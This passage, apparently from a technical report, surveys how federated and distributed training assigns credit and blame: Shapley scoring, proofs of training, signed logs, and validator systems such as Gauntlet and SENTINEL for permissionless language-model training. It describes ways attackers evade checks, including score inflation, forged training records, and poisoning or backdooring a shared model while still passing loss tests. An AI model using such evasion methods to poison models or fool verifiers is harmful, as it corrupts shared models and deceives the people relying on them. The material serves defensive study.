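Without A, the gain drops from 80 to 60, so A's leave-one-out value is 20. B's is also 20, and C's is 0. These values add up to 40, half of the group's gain, because A and B can each partly make up for the other's absence. If their data were identical, so that both together gained only 60, each would score 0, the same as C.

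The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by considering every group that a client could join. For *n* clients it is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The fraction takes the gain from adding client *i* to a group *S* and divides it by the number of groups of that size. For A, the gain is 60 when it joins nobody, 20 when it joins B, 60 when it joins C and 20 when it joins both:

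$$\phi_A=\frac13\left(\frac{60}{1}+\frac{20}{2}+\frac{60}{2}+\frac{20}{1}\right)=40$$

The same result follows if the clients arrive one at a time in random order. A arrives before B half the time and adds 60. Otherwise it adds 20, so it adds 40 on average. B also adds 40 on average and C adds 0, for a total of 80.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total value, clients that contribute equally get equal scores, a client that never adds anything gets zero, and scores from separate tasks can be added together. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last property matters little in federated learning, where the effects of updates don't simply add up.

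### Making the calculation affordable

Calculating the exact Shapley value requires training a separate model for every non-empty group of clients. Ten clients can form 1,023 such groups, so training the models one after another at a day each would take nearly three years.

A common shortcut is to train once and keep the clients' updates. In each round, the server combines the updates of every possible group, tests the resulting models, and then averages the scores over the rounds. With ten clients, it still has to test 1,024 models per round, but testing takes much less computation than training. In tests with nine clients on four image datasets, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that this method ranked clients almost exactly as the true Shapley value did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 to 1.00 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation for leave-one-out was only 0.48 to 0.75.

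GTG-Shapley saves more time by sampling only some of the orders in which clients could join, skipping rounds in which the model barely improved, and stopping partway through an order once further clients would add little. Methods that need less computation score each client by how closely its update matches the average, without evaluating groups of clients.

These methods can disagree badly. Pejo and colleagues scored five clients with very uneven amounts of data:

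| Share of the data | Score by similarity to the average | Score by GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 |
| 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 |
| 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 |

If the five clients split €10,000 in proportion to their scores, the client with the most data would get €5,560 under one method and €1,870 under the other. The smallest client would get €540 and €1,980, respectively.

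Pejo and colleagues interpret this as a difference between measuring quantity and measuring quality. Another of their tests suggests that me-too scores of this kind measure quality poorly. They gave five clients labels ranging from correct to entirely random, and GTG-Shapley scored the client with correct labels at 0.203 and the one with random labels at 0.189. Scores varied between repeated runs by more than this difference. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) also warns that Shapley estimates are uncertain because both the approximation and the training involve chance.

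### Choosing the test

Leave-one-out and Shapley values both depend on *v*, so someone has to choose the test data for measuring accuracy. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume a test set that represents the whole population, with equal numbers of examples from each category. Ten hospitals could easily disagree about which test set is representative. If it contains only adults, the children's hospital might score zero or below, even though its data may be the only reason the model works on children.

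The choice of aggregation rule also affects the scores. Pejo and colleagues found that when the server used the robust rules Krum or Zeno instead of plain averaging, GTG-Shapley sometimes gave a higher score to a client that had deliberately mislabelled its data. The robust rule had limited the damage, so the attacker looked less harmful.

### Scores when updates are hidden

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the old and new shared models. Client *i* also has its own update, so it can subtract the update from the new model, or add it to the old one, and test the results. Leave-one-out therefore still works, but each client has to calculate its own score and can lie about it.

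Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores for this setting. The first, Fair-Private, averages a client's leave-one-out value and the gain it would produce alone, then rescales all the scores to add up to the total gain. A's average is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40, and the three scores are 40, 40 and 0, exactly the Shapley values. But if C falsely reports 40, the reports add up to 120, and after rescaling all three clients get about 27.

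The second, Everybody-Else, takes a client's score from the other clients' reports. Each client reports how much better the full group does than that client alone, and how much the group gains without it. A reports 20 and 60, which average 40. B reports the same. C reports 80 and 80, because the others did all the work. Each client's score is the sum of the other two averages divided by four, the square of the number of other clients:

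| Client | Average of its reports | Score | Score if C reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 40 |

So C gets a quarter of the reward for doing nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since a real free rider would disguise its update anyway. That reasoning is weak if the aim is to stop rewarding free riders.

The last column shows a second problem. The paper says that clients can't directly manipulate their own scores, and acknowledges that a client can lower other clients' scores with false reports. But the scores are rescaled to a fixed total, so a client that lowers the others' scores raises its own. C doubles its score by reporting zeros. The paper suggests replacing the average with a median or checking for unusual reports, which should help in larger groups.

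When the reports were honest, both scores ranked nine clients much as the true Shapley value did, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. Both also require every client to have the test set.

### Judging clients by the company they keep

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, found that a server can sometimes rank clients by data quality even when it sees only the sums of their updates. The server needs a test set and a list of who took part in each round. As in FedGT, a bad client spoils the results of its groups, but here the groups come from the ordinary random selection of clients.

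The server applies three rules:

- If a round improved the model more than the previous one did, everyone in it gains a point.
- If a round improved the model less than the next one did, everyone in it loses a point.
- If a round made the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Suppose A and B take part in round 1, which raises accuracy by 3 points. C and D take part in round 2, which lowers it by 1, and A and C take part in round 3, which raises it by 2. Because round 3 had a better result than round 2, A and C each gain a point, and C and D each lose one. C and D each lose another because round 2 made the model worse. The totals are A +1, B 0, C −1 and D −2. C lost two points for sharing round 2 with D, and it would take many more rounds to show whether C deserved to lose them.

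Pejó and colleagues tested groups of 5, 25 and 100 clients over 100 rounds, with clients whose data differed only in how many labels were wrong. The client rankings were better than chance in all 12 settings but got worse as the group grew. An attacker that reversed its updates scored 23 to 27 points below the honest clients in a group of five, but only 1.4 to 5 points below them in a group of 100. Free riders that sent zeros were harder to find. A single free rider among 25 clients scored between 0 and 6.6 points below the honest clients. When there were two, they scored slightly above the honest clients in one setting.

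The researchers regard this as both a privacy leak and a useful tool. It does not work if every client takes part in every round, because all clients then get the same score, so the ten hospitals could not use it. It also does not work if participation is hidden, so the pseudonyms in WhiteCloak and VeilFL would protect all clients, including those with poor data.

### Inflating the score

When clients are paid according to a score, they have a reason to raise that score. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banks that share the profits from a joint model in proportion to their contributions. A bank with poor data could raise its score and take part of the others' shares.

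ACE, an attack by Xu and colleagues, resembles delta weights. The client stores the last few shared models, predicts the next one and sends an update that points towards it. Many scoring methods give high scores to clients whose updates resemble the average, and the prediction resembles it closely. The attacker needs no good data and no access to other clients' updates or the server's test set. ACE worked against five scoring methods without harming the final model's accuracy, and none of the six countermeasures that Xu and colleagues tried was adequate.

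Pejo and colleagues showed that an attacker can also inflate scores based on leave-one-out and Shapley values by training its update directly on the server's test set. On income data split evenly among five clients, this raised the attacker's GTG-Shapley score by 76% to 160% in a single round. The attacker needed the whole test set and the other clients' updates in advance, which is a strong assumption, although a client that also ran the server would have both.

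Researchers have argued that a client that trains on the test set may deserve its higher contribution score, because the model does better on the agreed measure. But a hospital that did this could raise the model's test score without making it any better for new patients. Keeping the test set secret would prevent this, though it conflicts with secure aggregation methods that give every client the test set.

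An attacker can also frame someone else by lowering their score, which took as little as 1% to 3% of the test set. However, the attacker's own score fell more than the target's, and repeating the attack damaged the model enough that the server could detect it by monitoring the model's performance.

The problem is worse when there is no central server and clients report scores themselves. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) proposes a method for this peer-to-peer setting and tests it against clients that add a constant to their own score in every round and clients that collude to raise one another's scores.

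### Low value is not misconduct

C's score of 0 could mean that C refused to train or that it trained carefully on records that taught the model nothing new. A client may also score low without breaking a rule if its data duplicate another client's, it has few records, or the test set leaves out its patients.

The hospitals could still use scores to divide income if they agreed on the method and the test set beforehand, but the methods disagree enough to call for caution. An accusation of free riding needs evidence that the hospital did not do the training it promised. FRIDA's canaries come closer to providing that evidence than any score does, because clients are told to train on them and either do or don't, though the test can still be wrong about which. A proof of the training itself would be stronger evidence.

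A low score can be a reason to ask the clinic what data it has. Clients with high scores may also have poor data, since the ACE attack can inflate their scores.

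## What evidence lets others check an accusation?

Suppose the server announces that the fourth hospital sent the −20. The server runs most of the detectors described so far, so the other hospitals have no independent evidence for the accusation. The server may have made a mistake, or its operator may have tampered with the model and want to blame someone else. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a dishonest server can manipulate the average, alter the similarity scores that led to an exclusion, or leave updates out.

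In TAPAS, signed messages settle disputes over whether a client's data failed a check. Accusations about events in earlier rounds, or inside someone else's computer, need other kinds of evidence.

### Fixing who sent what

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If every hospital signs and posts the fingerprint of its update before the server combines the updates, neither the hospital nor the server can later substitute another update.

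Suppose the fourth hospital signed a fingerprint for round 12 that begins 7c1e. Months later somebody finds a backdoor, and the server's operator produces a poisoned update and claims the hospital sent it in that round. Anyone can check the claim by hashing the file. If the result begins e05b, the file is not what the hospital signed, and the accusation fails. If the result matches the full fingerprint, the hospital can't disown the update unless somebody stole its signing key.

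A fingerprint alone can leak a simple update, because a rival could hash every plausible value until one matched. The hospital therefore adds a long random number to the update before hashing it, and reveals that number only to whoever judges the dispute. This makes the fingerprint a commitment, like those ACORN's clients send.

The fingerprints and signatures for ten hospitals over 50 rounds take up only about 48 kilobytes. A method such as FLForensics still needs the updates themselves, but with signed fingerprints, each hospital could store its own updates and hand them over when an investigation starts. Anyone who broke into the server would then not find the updates there. A guilty hospital might claim to have lost its files, but that would be suspicious.

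### Keeping a single version of the log

Changes to a log are easier to detect if each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who rewrites round 12 then has to rewrite every later round, which changes the latest fingerprint. A server that runs the log could still keep two versions and show one to the first five hospitals and the other to the rest. The hospitals can catch this by comparing their latest fingerprints after every round, which takes one short message from each.

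Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a broadcast channel for clients who know one another. For strangers, they suggest a public bulletin board that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain. A blockchain is a log that many independent computers copy and agree on, so no single operator can rewrite it.

BlockFLow, which researchers at MIT published in 2020, was an early system of this kind. Clients added noise to their models for privacy, scored one another's models on their own data, and reported the scores to a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which paid them accordingly. It was designed to withstand collusion by up to half of the clients. Its log recorded each score and who gave it, but a score was one client's opinion of another, and a client with unusual patients might honestly give a good model a low score. VeilFL's public log records faults that cryptographic checks have confirmed, so it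 depends less on clients' opinions.

Storing data on a blockchain also costs money, and nobody can delete it. Storing a commitment there is harmless, but storing a whole model might not be, since an attacker can extract private data from the model years later.

### Rerunning the training

A signed fingerprint identifies the sender of an update but doesn't show how the sender made it. In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and others proposed proof-of-learning to show that somebody had done the work of training a model. The trainer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which examples it used in each step. A checker picks some of the intervals, retrains from the saved copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Rerunning a tenth of the steps takes about a tenth of the computation of the original training.

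The results never match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so the checker has to accept any result that is close enough. The original paper argued from experiments that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

Later attacks refuted this by exploiting the tolerance. A forger who already has the finished model can invent intermediate copies leading up to it, then make tiny changes to the training examples until training from each copy lands close enough to the next. In 2023 a group that included some of the original designers published forgeries that took less computation and worked across many settings of the checker. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

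As with PeerReview's replaying of logs, the checker would need a hospital's patient records. An auditor with legal access could do the rerun inside the hospital, but the other nine hospitals would then have to trust the auditor's report.

### Proving the training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a visit. The hospital would prove that running the agreed training procedure on this round's shared model, with records that match the fingerprint it committed to, produces exactly the update it sent. A free rider that hadn't trained could not make such a proof. An attacker would also have no tolerance to exploit, because the proof covers every step of the arithmetic.

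Proofs of training are slow to produce. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and others published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 pictures for an image model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, no matter how long the training had been. A hospital that trains on 4,000 pictures once per round would take 250 such steps, and proving them at that speed would take about two and a half days.

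*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) reduces the work by proving something weaker. Each client sets aside some of its own data as a private test batch. After training, it publishes its model with commitments to the model and the batch, then proves that the model achieves a stated loss (a measure of error) on the batch, without revealing the batch. The proof covers only the model's performance on data the client picked, not the training.

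These are their proving times for a batch of ten examples:

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary processor | Data-centre GPU | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 3,600 | 3.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Text model | 29,000 | 6 minutes | 44 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Image model | 1.3 million | 11 minutes | 76 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

For the image model, the prover also needs a 31-gigabyte key file, which rules out phones. The image model does about 300 times as much arithmetic as the text model but takes less than twice as long to prove, which doesn't fit Taherpour and Wang's description of proving time as roughly proportional to the arithmetic in the model. It is therefore hard to predict from these tests how long a larger model would take to prove.

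Clients publish the model and keep training while they generate the proof, which is due within two rounds. Taherpour and Wang call two rounds sufficient for the image model, but those last 48 to 60 seconds and the proof takes 76 seconds. A client with one GPU would miss the deadline and fall further behind every round.

### Fines for fake training

ZK-HybridFL has no central server. Clients post their models to a shared ledger, and each new entry endorses up to four earlier ones with valid proofs and low losses. Each endorsement adds weight to an entry according to how much money the endorser has staked. Once an entry has enough weight, it counts towards the shared model, and clients with larger stakes count for more. If somebody challenges an entry, a committee rechecks the proof and can remove the entry by a two-thirds majority.

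An exact copy of an old model is easy to catch because its commitment is identical to the old one. The basic proof doesn't stop a client that adds a little noise to an old model, takes a single small training step and stops, or tests its model on unusually easy examples. Taherpour and Wang therefore add two more proofs, one showing that the client's update is neither too large nor too small, and another showing that the model's internal response to 400 public examples has changed noticeably since the previous round.

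In a simulation with 15 clients, the five faulty ones submitted 500 disguised updates over 100 rounds. The size limits rejected 385 and the response test another 96, for a total of 481 (96%). The remaining 19 looked just like updates from the slowest honest clients.

Taherpour and Wang don't report how many honest updates failed the same checks, but their settings suggest that some would. The upper size limit is 1.8 times the previous round's median update size, and the lower limit is a fifth of that, or 0.36 times the median. A small clinic's honest update would fail if it were a third of the median size. The response test's threshold is the 95th percentile of the previous round's scores, so if scores stay similar between rounds, about one update in 20 will fail even when everyone is honest.

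Such errors matter because a failed proof costs money. In the simulations, a client that fails loses half its stake, while each accepted update earns 5%. At those rates, if the 5% compounds, the clinic would need about 15 accepted updates to recover from one mistaken rejection. The faulty clients' share of the total stake fell from half to 15% in the simulations. With 30% of the clients faulty, weighting clients by stake kept accuracy on handwritten digits at about 88%, compared with 72% when every client counted equally.

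The paper is inconsistent about this penalty. In the main text, clients who submit invalid entries lose nothing, because honest mistakes and network delays happen, and only people who bring false challenges pay. The simulations follow the opposite rule and halve stakes. Anyone deploying the system would have to choose between these rules before taking deposits from hospitals.

Clients also give up a good deal of privacy, because each one publishes its whole model on the ledger. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that attackers could still try to extract training data from these models, and they leave secure aggregation to later work.

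### Proof of having taken part

Sometimes a client needs evidence in its own favour. A hospital that wants a share of a company's income from a diagnostic tool built on the hospitals' model, or wants its patients' data removed, first has to show that it took part in the training. Some earlier systems put the participants' names on a public ledger. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets a client prove participation without giving its name.

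At the end of a round, the participating clients jointly sign the new shared model with a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough members of the group contribute and doesn't reveal which ones did. The server also sends each of these clients the same secret key. The company receives the model, the group's public key and a check value, which is the public key scrambled with the secret key.

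When a hospital makes its claim, it sends the joint signature, and the company tests whether the hospital knows the secret. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after dividing by 23, the public key is 4 and the secret is 3. The check value is 18, the remainder of 4³ = 64. The company disguises the 4 by squaring it and sends 16. The hospital raises 16 to the power of 3 and returns the remainder, 2. The company undoes its disguise by raising 2 to the power of 6, which gives 64. The remainder is 18, matching the check value. The company never learns the secret, and the exchange looks the same whichever hospital takes part.

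FedPoP adds 0.97 seconds to a round with 100 clients when a tenth of them drop out. A claim takes 0.06 seconds. The group also has to create its signing keys, which took 49 seconds for 100 clients when 90 had to sign.

The proof shows only that the claimant holds the group's signature and secret. Every participant gets the same ones, so a hospital could pass them to an outsider, who could then make the same claim successfully. The server also has both, and İşler and colleagues assume it follows the protocol. The company also compares fingerprints of the hospital's model and its own, so retraining the model slightly, or even rounding its parameters, would make an honest claim fail.

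A free rider that signs at the end gets the same proof as everyone else. Because the claimant stays anonymous, the proof can't help trace a poisoner. Clients can also block the proof by refusing to sign. If the ten hospitals require nine signatures, two refusals leave the whole group without a proof for that round.

### Checking the server's arithmetic

In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server has to prove that it combined the updates as agreed. Each client scales its update to a standard length, posts a commitment to every parameter on the bulletin board, and sends the update itself to the server. The server adds up all the updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the total, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). It drops the clients below a threshold and averages the others. Here is a small example with two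 parameters, in which the threshold is the average similarity:

| Hospital | Scaled update | Similarity to the total (1.2, −0.2) | Outcome, threshold 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.99 | kept |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.69 | kept |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.46 | dropped |

The server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to everyone and averaged the right updates. It can't prove that hospital B should be dropped, because B's similarity of 0.69 is above the threshold of 0.41. It also can't ignore B's submission without being caught, because the checker confirms that the proof covers every signed commitment posted before the deadline. Across the attacks that Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, the method reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to make and check.

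A threshold based on the average similarity always excludes at least one client unless all the similarities are equal. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that the basic method could exclude up to half of the honest clients when there is no attacker, and describe an extra test for deciding whether to exclude anyone.

The proofs deliberately hide which clients the server dropped, and even how many, because an attacker who could see its rejections would learn how far it could push its updates. But an excluded client doesn't find out either. A children's hospital whose updates point in an unusual direction could train for a year without ever influencing the model, and the published proofs would only confirm that the server had followed the rules. The method therefore gives good evidence against a dishonest server, but it can identify a dishonest client only when that client's update doesn't have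 the standard length. The server can then stop and open the client's commitments, so that everybody can see the fault.

The server sees every update, so the hospitals would have to give up secure aggregation. Committing to each parameter separately also produces a lot of data. At a typical 32 bytes per commitment, a model with a million parameters needs 32 megabytes of commitments per client per round, about eight times the size of the update.

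### Hardware that the server can't rewind

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area where even the machine's owner can't see or change it. The chip signs a statement of which program is running, and clients can check the signature before sending their data. The server could do the averaging there, add noise for privacy, and release only the result.

The sealed area's weak point is that it loses its memory when it restarts. The server therefore has to store the area's saved state, and a dishonest server can return an old copy. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain why this matters for a training method in which the noise in each round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

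In a simplified example, the updates in round 1 sum to 20 and the hardware adds noise of 5, so the server sees 25. In round 2, the hardware subtracts that 5 and adds some fresh noise. The server fills round 2 with false clients whose updates it knows sum to 10. The result is 10 − 5 plus the fresh noise, which on its own reveals little. But a server that can rewind to the start of round 2 and run it hundreds of times can average the fresh noise away and learn that the earlier noise was 5 and the real sum was 20. The chip would sign a truthful statement every time, because the right program ran.

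In Takagi and Hasegawa's design, a randomly chosen group of clients audits the saved state in each round, checking that it follows from the previous one, and the hardware completes the sum only if they approve. A server that controlled a tenth of the clients would have a one in 100 million chance of controlling all of eight randomly chosen auditors, which is about the failure rate the paper aims for. If all eight had to approve, one auditor's dead battery could stop the round, so the number of auditors is a compromise between security, communication and tolerance of dropouts. The ten hospitals could all check every round.

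This evidence depends on the security of the chip, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas by measuring timing and other side effects. The clients also have to trust the manufacturer that vouches for the signatures.

### A server that doesn't pay

A server can also cheat by accepting the work and not paying for it. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that refuses to record the rewards, records them but never releases the money, or announces one allocation and records another.

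In SettleFL, the server deposits the reward money with a program on a blockchain before training starts. After each round, it signs and records a commitment to the table of all rewards so far, and sends the table to the clients. Each client checks that its own reward is there and that the table matches the commitment. A valid new table must repeat all earlier rounds unchanged. If hospital 4 earned €100 in each of rounds 1 and 2, but the table recorded in round 3 shows €0 for round 2, the server can't prove that the new table follows from the previous one.

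SettleFL enforces the rule in two ways. In the cheaper version, anybody can challenge a table, and the server loses a deposit unless it answers with a proof. If the challenge is false, the challenger loses a deposit instead. In the other version, the server attaches a proof to every table, so nobody has to watch for mistakes or wait for a challenge period to end.

If the server records nothing after round 7, the hospitals stop training. They lose one round's pay, because the blockchain already holds their rewards for the first six rounds. When parties must post deposits against silence, they are usually penalized for a missing message whatever its cause, but here the hospitals can limit their loss without deciding whether the server crashed or cheated.

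On a public test network with 800 clients and 50 rounds, the whole process would have cost $4.00 in the cheaper version and $5.54 in the other, at February 2026 prices. Paying the clients accounted for $3.43 of each total. Fees about 270 times higher were common on Ethereum a few years earlier, and at that level the cheaper version would cost more than $1,000.

The protection is incomplete because, in the published pseudocode, only the server can close the task, which starts the payout. In the cheaper version, clients can get around a server that never closes the task by filing a challenge and waiting for the deadline to pass. The other version disables challenges, and the pseudocode gives clients no other way to reach the money, so the server could apparently freeze it.

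Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that checking the tables pays better than not checking, but it counts the server's forfeited deposit as income for each client that checks, even when the server is honest and forfeits nothing. A simpler reason for clients to check is that their own pay depends on it.

SettleFL guarantees that clients receive the rewards in the table, but it does not check the scores that determine those rewards. If the server deliberately gives the fourth hospital an unfair contribution score of zero, SettleFL will record that score and pay the hospital nothing.

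### Correct training on false records

In Malandrino and Chiasserini's experiment, one client labelled every letter x as the digit 9 and otherwise trained normally. That client could sign the fingerprint of its update and make a valid zero-knowledge proof of every training step, and a checker who reran its training would get the same result. Under ZK-HybridFL it might also look like a good client, because its private test batch would come from the same mislabelled data. Its model's prediction of 9 for an x would match the label in the test batch, so the proof would correctly show a low loss.

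ZK-HybridFL lets anyone test a model on the public examples and challenge it if its loss there differs from the stated loss by more than 0.01. But an honest children's hospital would also fail this test, because its patients differ from the public examples.

None of these proofs shows where the data came from. A hospital can commit to records of invented patients as easily as to real ones. Some cameras already sign their pictures, and a scanner could do the same, which would make it harder to invent or alter an image. The signature wouldn't help with the label, which a person adds later.

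Commitments make an inspection more useful. If the hospital commits to its list of records before training and proves that it trained on exactly those, it can't clean them up when an auditor arrives. The auditor can choose records at random from the committed list and compare them with the patients' files. If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. Without a proof that ties the update to the list, the hospital could commit to clean records and train on others, so proofs of training may be worth using for inspections even though they are slow.

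The auditor would still have to work out why a label was wrong, because hospitals that label scans by different methods will disagree even when none of them has cheated.

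## How is blame assigned when anyone may join the training?

The ten hospitals know one another, and an auditor can visit any of them. But some projects now train language models over the internet with people they know only by an account number or a network address. A participant may be a company with a rack of rented processors or a volunteer with a gaming computer, and either can leave at any time and return under another name.

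### Computing power from strangers

Training a large language model takes more computing power than most groups can afford, so several projects pool machines owned by volunteers or by strangers paid in cryptocurrency. One such run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model did roughly as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre processors. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* a run in May and June 2026 in which 330 outside machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days.

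Covenant-72B's training closely resembled federated learning. In each round, every participant started from the shared model, trained for 30 steps and sent back an update. But the participants supplied processors rather than private data such as hospital records, and most of the text came from the public web. Their updates could reveal little private information, so each participant put its update in an online folder that all the others could read.

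When all participants draw on the same pool of text, anybody can test an update directly, which largely removes the conflict between privacy and attribution. Honest updates are also more alike, so an odd update is better evidence of a fault than it would be among hospitals with different patients. But the organisers lack a reliable way to link an account to a person.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

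*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used. The team first tried it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for computing work. A computer called a validator scores the participants.

Each round ends with a short "put window" in which participants must upload their updates. The validator ignores updates that arrive outside this window. Timestamps from the storage service and the blockchain's clock show when an update arrived.

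The validator then runs some low-compute checks on many participants, looking for late, missing or malformed updates and out-of-date copies of the model. To find out-of-date copies, it has each participant send two numbers from every block of parameters and measures how far they are from its own. In this system, each round moves a parameter up or down by a fixed amount, so the distance shows roughly how many rounds behind the participant is. A participant more than about three rounds behind fails.

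A more expensive test measures whether the update improves the model:

$$\text{LossScore}=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a random sample of text $D$, $\theta$ is the shared model, $\Delta$ is the participant's update and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. The validator tests each update by itself, which avoids the combinations of participants that make Shapley values slow to compute. Even so, it could test only five participants per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run.

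Scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant that keeps working the same way. The validator therefore ranks the five and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant's rating rises when its updates rank above other participants' updates.

Public updates make copying easy. A participant could post somebody else's update as its own, or register twice and send the same update from both accounts. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of text in each round, and the validator checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on random text:

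$$\mu\leftarrow\gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}}-\text{LossScore}_{\text{random}})$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the running average $\mu$ changes. If a participant that did its work gets +1 in 80% of checks, its average settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier never trained on its assigned text, so it gets +1 and −1 about equally often and its average stays near 0. Each failure of the low-compute checks also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it by about three-quarters.

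The final score is $\mu$ times the rating, so a copier scores close to zero however good the copied update is. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and pays in proportion to the squares. Scores of 12, 7 and 2 become 10, 5 and 0 after subtraction and 100, 25 and 0 after squaring, so the three participants receive 80%, 20% and nothing. The participant with the lowest score always gets nothing, even if everybody is honest.

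The scores also decide whose updates go into the model. The first run used only the 15 highest scorers' updates and weighted them equally. Participants scaled these updates to the same length before adding them, so that nobody could ruin the model with one very large update.

In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a participant that trained on twice as much text gained a higher rating, and one that was three rounds behind lost rating quickly. The simulations did not include a copier, and one that mixed a stolen update with a little training on its own portion of text might pass the check. The loss test also detects backdoors poorly, because a participant could train on its assigned text plus a few doctored examples and still improve the model on ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may miss some malicious behaviour.

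Gauntlet deliberately lets participants depart from the standard training procedure. They may train on extra text or change the settings, and they score higher if this helps. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one, which suggests that participants made such changes. This makes it hard to say what would count as a breach, beyond copying and missing the window.

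### What it means to be left out

During the training of Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted an update at each step, and Gauntlet selected an average of 16.9 of them. The three in ten who were not selected were not necessarily cheating.

Most of the gap has an innocent explanation. The organisers accepted at most 20 updates at a time and deliberately kept more participants active than there were places, so that a substitute was ready if somebody dropped out. With an average of 24.4 participants submitting per step, at least 4.4 would have missed out even if every update had been perfect. The validator therefore passed over at most 3.1 per step for other reasons, such as a slow machine, an outdated copy of the model or suspected copying. Lidin and colleagues do not give separate figures for these reasons.

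A participant left out of a round ranked low or failed a check, and neither proves bad faith. The participant can still earn money, because payments in the published design depend on the score, not on selection. Selection doesn't prove good faith either, since a careful poisoner could rank highly.

Bittensor accounts can change owners, so a run of suspicious scores may belong to an account's previous owner. At least 70 accounts contributed to Covenant-72B, but more people may have taken part for the same reason.

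### When an honest worker looks guilty

Gauntlet requires every participant to hold the whole model, but models of this size don't fit on a single consumer graphics card. Projects like Agora divide the model by layers into a pipeline of stages, and several machines, called workers, hold copies of each stage. One worker runs the first few layers on a batch of text and sends its outputs, called activations, to a worker at the next stage. After the last stage, the system measures the error and sends gradients back through the stages so that each worker can adjust its own layers.

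One corrupt worker can therefore spoil the results of everyone after it. In this small example, each stage has a single number as its output, and a checker accepts anything within 60% of the normal value:

| Stage | Normal output | Accepted range | Output after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the attacker | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2, honest, doubles its input | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 3 |
| 3, honest, squares its input | 4 | 1.6 to 6.4 | 9 |

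The attacker's output passes, and the only worker outside its range is the honest one at stage 3.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a way to find the real culprit. They route all messages between stages through verifiers, which are cheap computers that the project's organisers control. Each verifier keeps a moving average of what its stage normally produces:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

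Here $\bar h_t$ is the average output of the stage's workers at step *t*. With $\beta$ = 0.9, an old average of 2.0 and a new output of 3.0 give a new average of 2.1, so the average follows gradual changes in the model but barely reacts to a sudden one. Verifiers keep the same kind of average for gradients. The averages start from a warm-up period with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in most of the tests.

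The verifier then measures how far each worker's output is from the moving average in four ways, including the average difference and the proportion of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent ones. If the middle half of recent distances were between 0.9 and 1.1 and the median was 1.0, the usual rule would flag a distance at least 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 from the median. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1%.

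When a verifier flags a worker, it notifies the verifiers at later stages. They mark any further anomalies in that batch as tainted by the earlier one, avoid blaming their own workers for them, and leave the batch out of their statistics. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of the real one, so training continues.

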